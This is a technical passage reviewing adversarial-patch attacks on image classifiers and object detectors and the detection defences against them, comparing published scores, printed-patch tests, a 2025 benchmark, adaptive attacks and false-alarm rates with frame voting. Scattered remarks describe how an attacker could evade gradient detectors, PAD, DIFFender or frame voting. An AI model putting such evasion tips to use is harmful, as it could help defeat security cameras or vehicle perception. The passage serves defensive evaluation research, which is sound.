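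Designing a patch to survive printing removes some of the steep gradients and high frequencies from the image file, but to a lesser extent from the camera frame. Replacing 1-pixel squares with 20-pixel squares lowers the mean gradient in the file from 361 to 25 but raises it in the frame from 14 to 118. To evade a gradient detector, the attacker would have to penalize steep gradients in the patch at the size the camera records.

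A patch can also survive shrinking without being smooth. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) divided the patch into superpixels, small groups of neighbouring pixels with a single colour, and optimised their shapes and colours together. The two best patches lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people to 16.3 and 22.2 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for an ordinary patch. They were also usually stronger when shown on a screen 2 to 9 metres from the camera. Because superpixels have hard edges, such a patch can be coarse and still have steep gradients.

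Bagley and colleagues also found that their patches were about as strong in digital tests with the total variation penalty as without it. Moderate smoothing therefore seems to weaken a patch only a little, but they did not measure how much smoother the penalty made the patches.

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that routine smoothing isn't enough to hide a patch. They used a total variation penalty to make their universal patches smoother, but local gradient smoothing still undid most of the damage unless the attacker added smoothness specifically to defeat that defense.

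Shrestha and colleagues designed their patches to have little high-frequency content. They suggest that this may make the patches harder for gradient detectors to find, but they did not test it. Their full set of design constraints lowered the success rate of a 1.2-metre patch from 4.2 to 0.1 percent. Those constraints also limited the patch's colours and kept it close to an ordinary design, so the effect of removing high frequencies alone on the success rate is unknown.

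### APRICOT: photographs of printed patches

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches for *APRICOT*. Each patch was designed to make an object detector find something that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The loss they describe averages over rotations and sizes but has no smoothness or printability penalty.

The patches were printed 10 inches (25 centimetres) wide on matte card. In summer 2019, 20 volunteers each took three patches to at least five public places and photographed them with their phones, indoors and outdoors and from various distances and angles. A patch typically covers about 2 percent of the image, and the card is bent in about a quarter of the photographs.

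The patches made the object detectors they were designed for report the intended object in 23 to 50 percent of digital images but only 3 to 17 percent of photographs. Patch size may explain much of this gap, because the digital patches covered 5 to 25 percent of the image. Among patches for Faster R-CNN that covered less than 10 percent of the image, the success rate was 7 percent in digital images and 15 percent in photographs.

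Braunegg and colleagues also trained a network to find patches, using ordinary photographs with digital patches pasted in. It reached an average precision of 94.3 percent on the photographs of printed patches, counting a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. A network trained on patches of random noise reached 93.6 percent. Enough of a patch's colour, shape and texture therefore survives printing for a detector to find it without relying on a trace that only optimised patches have. Most of the highest-confidence false alarms were colourful objects with a strong texture.

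Both networks had also learned to recognise ordinary objects. Without that training, average precision fell to 73.9 percent with adversarial patches and 47.8 percent with noise, so noise was a good substitute for the patches only when combined with training on ordinary objects.

Another detector used an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs to rebuild small windows of the image. The autoencoder rebuilt patches poorly, which made them easy to spot, but it also rebuilt foliage poorly. Foliage causes the same problem for Jedi.

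Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) tested the edge-based detector from *Adversarial Patch Detection and Mitigation by Detecting High Entropy Regions* on part of APRICOT and on ordinary photographs. Its IoU of over 88 percent on images with patches suggests that a patch's edges survive printing and photography well, but this figure does not measure false alarms. The patches were also fairly easy to detect, since their makers had not tried to smooth them.

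IoU on APRICOT also depends on the annotations, which were originally boxes. Half of the patch designs are round, and a mask that fits a round patch perfectly fills only 79 percent of its box when the patch faces the camera. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added hand-drawn masks and more accurate boxes.

The weakness of the printed patches also affects how to interpret the 2.27 percent attack success rate on APRICOT with PAD. Braunegg and colleagues found that, even without a defence, the patches made object detectors report the intended object in only 2 to 11 percent of photographs, depending on the detector.

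### SentiNet and Jujutsu on video

The developers of both transplant detectors filmed a printed copy of Brown's published toaster patch beside a single object.

| | SentiNet | Jujutsu |
|---|---|---|
| Object | banana | mobile phone |
| Frames with patch | 541 | about 430 |
| Frames in which the patch fooled the model | 100% | 80% |
| Recall | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Clean frames | 610 | about 430 |
| False positive rate | 9.8% | 3.0–5.5% |

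SentiNet had lower recall than in its digital test and about twice the false positive rate. Chou and colleagues found that a majority vote over the preceding ten frames gave the right answer throughout both videos, so the errors were scattered.

Chen and colleagues had to enlarge Jujutsu's box from 102 to 142 pixels because the printed patch took up more of the frame than their digital ones. The larger box covers about 40 percent of the image. Larger boxes caused more false alarms in their digital tests, so the rate for one phone probably understates the problem. Jujutsu's false positive rate also depends on how much of the box it repairs in its final check. Repairing a quarter of the box lowered the rate to 1.1 percent, but recall fell to 86.8 percent.

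That partial repair restored the correct label in 82 percent of the attacked frames, compared with 42 percent of ImageNet images with digital patches. Chen and colleagues explain that filming a patch makes its pattern easier to disrupt.

These tests are small, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and hundreds of frames of one object amount to far fewer independent trials. Neither team optimised the printed patch against its own detector. Both detectors rely on saliency and transplanting, so the videos don't show whether a patch's gradients or entropy survive filming.

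Printing rules out some of the attacks that transplant detectors miss. The single-image form of LaVAN, for example, is too sensitive to its position to work as a sticker. But a printed patch only has to tolerate changes in viewpoint and light, not a different scene, so an attacker who targets one fixed security camera could still make a patch that works only in that scene and that a transplant detector would miss.

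### Physical tests since 2025

In a broader test in 2025, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patches that hide people and took 540 images with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and under five levels of light. The patches became less effective with distance, as average precision for people rose from about 60 percent close up to 85 percent at 9 metres. With defences in place, average precision was 30 to 50 percent lower when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

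Defences that did well on digital patches generally also did well on printed ones. In example images, local gradient smoothing and NAPGuard both removed a printed patch effectively, so steep gradients can survive printing and a phone camera. But PAD, which was among the best defences in the digital tests, did worse than many others on prints because it often mistook people for patches. A printed patch also differs less from its surroundings in image quality, which may have contributed.

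Larger patterns are harder to defend against. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that clothes covered in an adversarial pattern defeated several patch defences in the physical world. Attackers make such clothes by printing one tile repeatedly on cloth, so no small region stands out from the rest of the garment.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their patch and photographed it on two toy cars, at distances scaled to match a view from the air. It did not fool the object detector in any of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. They tested no defences, but they warn that such tests need an ordinary design of the same size for comparison. In their simulation, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success against object detectors came from putting anything on the roof, whatever its pattern. Without that comparison,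 a defence would be credited with correcting detection errors that the adversarial pattern hadn't caused.

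## Why published detection scores disagree

Even digital tests can give very different scores for the same detector. The table compares each detector's score in its developers' own test with its score in a rival team's test.

| Detector | Developers' result | Rival team's result |
|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | 98.5% of successful attacks flagged | 73.0% flagged |
| Jujutsu | 95.9% of attacks flagged | 10.9% and 19.2% of patches located |
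| Local gradient smoothing | 70.9% robust accuracy | 53.9% robust accuracy |
| Jedi | 93.5% of patches located, indoors | 68.9% of images sorted correctly, outdoors |

Published detection scores disagree mostly because the teams used different patches or measured different things. Teams also tested rival detectors themselves, and each had a reason to tune its own more carefully. Chen and colleagues, who built Jujutsu, tested SentiNet and local gradient smoothing. Tarchoun and colleagues, who built Jedi, tested Jujutsu, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues, who built SpaNN, tested Jedi.

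### Smaller patches and coarser maps

The SentiNet paper used patches covering about 25 percent of the image. Chen and colleagues used patches covering 5 to 7 percent and switched the classifier from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. For a 224-pixel image, ResNet-50's last feature maps have only 7×7 cells, compared with 14×14 for VGG-16. If they computed Grad-CAM from that layer, as is usual, the patch covered about 3 cells instead of 49, which is too few for a mask to fit the patch well.

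Tuning probably matters less here. Chen and colleagues pasted each region onto 100 images, as SentiNet did, and used 400 clean images to set the decision boundary.

SentiNet's false positive rate also differed, at 4.8 percent in the first test and 7.7 percent in the second. The first figure comes from 19 false positives in 400 clean images, a sample small enough that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 7 percent. Chance could explain much of this gap, but not the drop in recall.

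The choice of classifier can affect false positives much more than recall. When Chen and colleagues ran Jujutsu on six more ImageNet classifiers, recall stayed between 97.8 and 99.9 percent, but the false positive rate ranged from 0.7 percent on SqueezeNet to 3.5 percent on GoogleNet.

### Flagging a patch is not the same as locating it

Jujutsu's gap is the largest in the table, and much of it may come from the scoring rule. Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as located only if the IoU exceeded 0.5. Jujutsu always marks a box of fixed size, which by default covers about 20 percent of the image. If a patch covering 7 percent of the image lies completely inside that box, the overlap is the whole patch and the combined area is the whole box:

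IoU = 7 / 20 = 0.35

Jujutsu has found every pixel of the patch and still fails. With a 5 percent patch the best possible score is 0.25.

On a 224-pixel image, a square patch has to be more than 72 pixels wide, or about 10 percent of the image's area, for the default 102-pixel box to pass. Even then, the box has to be well centred. An 80-pixel patch scores 0.62 if the centres coincide, but 0.46 if the box is 25 pixels off to one side.

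The main text of the Jedi paper gives neither the box size nor the patch sizes in this test. Since Jujutsu passed the test on 10.9 percent of patches in one dataset and 19.2 percent in the other, either some patches were larger than those in Jujutsu's own main tests or the box was not the default one. It is also unclear which attack was used against Jujutsu on ImageNet. The results table lists LaVAN, but the experiment description pairs ImageNet with Brown's universal patch, the kind Jujutsu was designed for.

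Tuning Jujutsu for the IoU test would make it worse at catching attacks, because a smaller box would raise the IoU but lower the recall. Chen and colleagues tried a 78-pixel box. A centred patch covering 7 percent of the image would score an IoU of 0.58 with this box and pass, but recall on ImageNet fell from 97.7 to 91.9 percent because the box missed the patch more often.

Tarchoun and colleagues' recovery figures support this explanation. They report that Jujutsu undid up to 65 percent of successful attacks, so it must have disabled many patches that they counted as not located. The pattern is the same for local gradient smoothing, which located 34 to 57 percent of ordinary patches but undid up to 75 percent of successful attacks.

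### Two kinds of robust accuracy

The two figures for local gradient smoothing have the same name but are calculated over different sets of images. Its developers counted all images, including those the classifier gets wrong without a patch, so the score could hardly exceed the clean accuracy of 75.6 percent. Chen and colleagues counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly without the patch and incorrectly with it. Jujutsu could therefore reach a robust accuracy of 77.5 percent with a classifier whose clean accuracy was 74.2 percent.

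Dividing 70.9 by 75.6 gives about 94 percent, which puts the developers' result on roughly the same basis as the later one. The real gap is therefore wider than it appears in the table.

Chen and colleagues tested the gradient defence with larger patches than its developers had used, covering 5 to 7 percent of the image instead of 2 to 4 percent, and placed them at random instead of near the border. A patch in the middle may hide the object, which darkening the patch doesn't restore. But hidden objects can't be the main reason the scores differ, because when Chen and colleagues blanked Jujutsu's whole box, which is three to four times the size of the patch, the classifier was still right on 75.2 percent of the attacked images. The gradient defence must have left many patches working or damaged too much of the rest of the picture.

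Both probably happened. Chen and colleagues observed that some patches did not stand out after the defence rescaled the gradients. They also report a false positive rate of 12.1 percent for the defence. It does not flag images as attacked, so this rate presumably counts clean images whose label it changed. They had kept the published threshold and strength, which the defence's developers chose for another classifier and 299-pixel images.

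A retest is more convincing if the testers first reproduce the original result. Chen and colleagues did this for Februus, a backdoor defence that uses a fixed threshold to find salient regions. Their copy matched the published results against backdoors, but its robust accuracy against adversarial patches was 0.2 percent, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the low score. Their own defence, Jujutsu, reached only 37.3 percent on the same face dataset, which they attribute to a poorly trained repair network.

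### SpaNN's comparison

Byrd Victorica and colleagues put several detectors through the same tests in 2025. One, Themis, looks for dense areas of strong activity in the model's first layer and raises an alarm if covering one changes the model's prediction. The table gives the percentage of images correctly classified as clean or attacked, so a detector that never raises an alarm scores about 50.

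| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one patch, attack worked | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| INRIA, one patch, attack failed | 92.1 | 81.8 | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| ImageNet, one patch, attack worked | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, one patch, attack failed | 96.4 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet, two patches, attack worked | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet, four patches, attack worked | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

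Themis came first with a single patch on ImageNet and last with two. It covers one area at a time, so if the other patch can fool the classifier alone, the classifier's output doesn't change and Themis raises no alarm. NAPGuard improved as patches were added, perhaps because it had more chances to find one. A paper that tested only single patches would have ranked Themis above SpaNN, and one that tested four would have ranked NAPGuard above Jedi.

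Scores also depend on whether the test includes failed attacks. On INRIA, the patch changed the model's output in only 23 percent of images. Counting failed attacks as well as successful ones lowers Jedi's accuracy from 68.9 to about 55 percent and raises SpaNN's slightly, to about 92 percent. Defenders need to detect failed attacks if they want early warning of an attacker, but can ignore them if they only want to prevent errors.

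SpaNN had an advantage because Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained a version of it for each dataset, but that doesn't explain its whole lead. A version trained without any attacked images still had higher overall accuracy than the other detectors in almost every test.

Jedi's score also depends on which of its two autoencoders the tester picks. Its developers released one for patches that fool classifiers and one for patches that hide people. Byrd Victorica and colleagues followed the original pairing of autoencoder and patch type, but someone who used the wrong autoencoder could publish a poor result without noticing the mistake.

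### The 2025 benchmark

Zheng and colleagues avoided many of these differences by running every defence on the same images. They took 1,000 photographs from two datasets, resized them to 416×416 pixels and made separate patches for each of 11 object detectors. The table ranks the nine empirical defences by average precision (%) for detecting people under hiding attacks. One of them, Z-Mask, checks for unusually strong activity inside the model. The worst case is a defence's lowest score across all combinations of attack and object detector. The clean scores come from the paper's supplement.

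| Defence | Mean under attack | Worst case | No patch | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | 32 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 |
| Z-Mask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 |
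| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12 |
| None | 30.7 | | 92.7 | |

The top three are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order means little. NAPGuard is third on average but had the highest score on five of the 11 object detectors, compared with four for NutNet and two for PAD. On YOLOv7, NutNet scored 63.7 percent, which is worse than the 65.1 percent with no defence. YOLOv7 resists the patches fairly well by itself, and NutNet lowers its score on clean images by 8 points.

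The leading methods differ more in their worst-case scores, where NutNet is well ahead. PAD takes about half a minute per image, so it is too slow for video regardless of its score.

Local gradient smoothing scored well above Jedi in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, whereas Jedi's developers had found the reverse for ordinary patches. But the benchmark used a modified version of local gradient smoothing. Zheng and colleagues thought the original's partial darkening was too weak for modern patches, so they kept its method of finding the patch and filled in the marked area as they did for the other defences. The result is therefore evidence that steep gradients locate these patches fairly well, but weaker evidence about the original defence as a whole.

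In the benchmark, the defences located larger patches more accurately but protected the object detector less well against them. A larger patch is a stronger attack and hides more of the person, so even a perfect mask leaves less for the object detector to recognise. Whether large patches seem easier to defend against therefore depends on whether a study scores masks or average precision.

The number of patches mattered less here than in Byrd Victorica and colleagues' tests. On YOLOv3, going from one patch to three lowered the scores of the nine defences by 1 to 7 points and the undefended score by 5.

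The ranking was roughly the same for appearing attacks, where the patch makes the object detector report a person who isn't there. PAD and NutNet removed every false detection on all six object detectors tested, and NAPGuard removed nearly all of them. Ad-YOLO did not help because it labelled the patch as a person.

Training data can change a defence's score by more than the gaps between defences in the table. Against one kind of clothing patch, the original version of NAPGuard scored 52.2 percent. Retraining it on APRICOT's photographs lowered the score to 43.9 percent, while retraining it on the benchmark's own patches raised it to 73.2 percent.

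### Rankings under adaptive attack

The ranking of defences changed when Zheng and colleagues optimised patches against each one. PAD resisted these attacks well, and they judged Z-Mask and Jedi relatively robust too. The attacks easily bypassed SAC and weakened NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO and local gradient smoothing. NutNet ranked first in the main table and DIFFender last, but NutNet was more vulnerable to these attacks.

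These results are much harder to compare than those in the main ranking, because the attacks came from different sources. Zheng and colleagues reused the developers' own adaptive attacks against Jedi, SAC, Z-Mask, DIFFender and NutNet. They designed new attacks for the other four defences, and three of those four proved vulnerable. Developers have little incentive to find the strongest attack on their own defence, so a new attack on Jedi or Z-Mask might have done better than the old one.

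PAD's result has another weakness. Zheng and colleagues couldn't differentiate through the segmentation network that PAD uses, so they made the patch match its surroundings in content and image quality. An attacker could replace the network with a differentiable stand-in, as in BPDA. Zheng and colleagues attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model, but an attacker can average over many random runs. Both defences may only increase the computation an attack needs, rather than prevent it.

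The adaptive attack that Byrd Victorica and colleagues designed against SpaNN also affected other detectors. NAPGuard's detection rate held at most attack settings, but it fell further than SpaNN's at the setting that put the most weight on evading SpaNN. The patches were weak at that setting, so the result gives little evidence about how to beat NAPGuard with a patch that still works.

### What a false positive rate means in use

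None of these scores shows how many alarms would be real, because the test sets contain far more attacks than a camera would see. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a patch and a detector has Jujutsu's average results before its extra check, 95.9 percent recall and a 3.3 percent false positive rate. Out of a million frames, 100 are attacked and the detector flags about 96 of them. It also flags about 33,000 of the 999,900 clean frames. The share of alarms that are real is

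96 / (96 + 33,000) ≈ 0.3 percent

At 30 frames per second, this means one false alarm every second. With the extra check, the false positive rate falls to 0.7 percent and the share of alarms that are real rises to about 1.3 percent.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, the same as the rate of attacks. Few tests could confirm such a rate, because a tester needs about 30,000 independent clean images without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. One of Byrd Victorica and colleagues' comparisons with NAPGuard had only 16 clean images, so each false alarm would add about 6 percentage points to the measured rate.

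How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it only triggers a repair of the image, most false alarms are harmless as long as the model still gives the right answer. If it stops a car or calls a guard, even 1 in 10,000 may be too many.

### Voting over frames

A defender with video can require several frames to agree. With a majority vote over ten frames, the alarm goes off if at least six are flagged. If each frame is flagged independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm is

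P = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 6 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of ten. For clean frames, p = 0.033 gives about 1 in 4 million. For attacked frames, p = 0.959 gives more than 99.99 percent. If one ten-frame window in 10,000 contains an attack, more than 99 percent of the alarms are now real.

Real frames are far from independent. Ten frames at 30 frames per second span a third of a second, in which the scene hardly changes. If the average correlation between the frames' results is ρ, then n frames give about as much information as

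n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8.

The worst false alarms are those that the same object sets off every time, because voting across frames can't remove them. Suppose they account for a tenth of the 3.3 percent false positive rate, for example when a small dog fits inside Jujutsu's box. Voting removes nearly all the others, which leaves a false positive rate of about 0.33 percent, and only about 3 percent of alarms are real. These repeated false alarms may account for more than a tenth, since Jujutsu's false alarms come mainly from a few objects that change the label of almost any image, and such an object would still be there in the next frame.

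Voting over ten frames removed every error in the banana video by Chou and colleagues. If errors were independent between frames, SentiNet's false positive rate of 9.8 percent would produce a wrong majority in only about one of every 7,600 windows, so the lack of errors across 610 frames is unsurprising. But a video of one object can't show how many other objects would be falsely flagged in every frame.

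Correlation between frames also helps the attacker, because a patch that the detector misses at one angle may go undetected for as long as the camera stays at that angle. If detection requires a majority of frames to be flagged, a patch on a screen can avoid it by appearing in no more than five frames out of ten.

Spacing the frames further apart makes them less alike but delays the alarm, and slow detectors already have a delay. Jujutsu takes about 0.35 seconds per image, so it needs about 3.5 seconds to process ten frames one after another. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 49 metres in that time.
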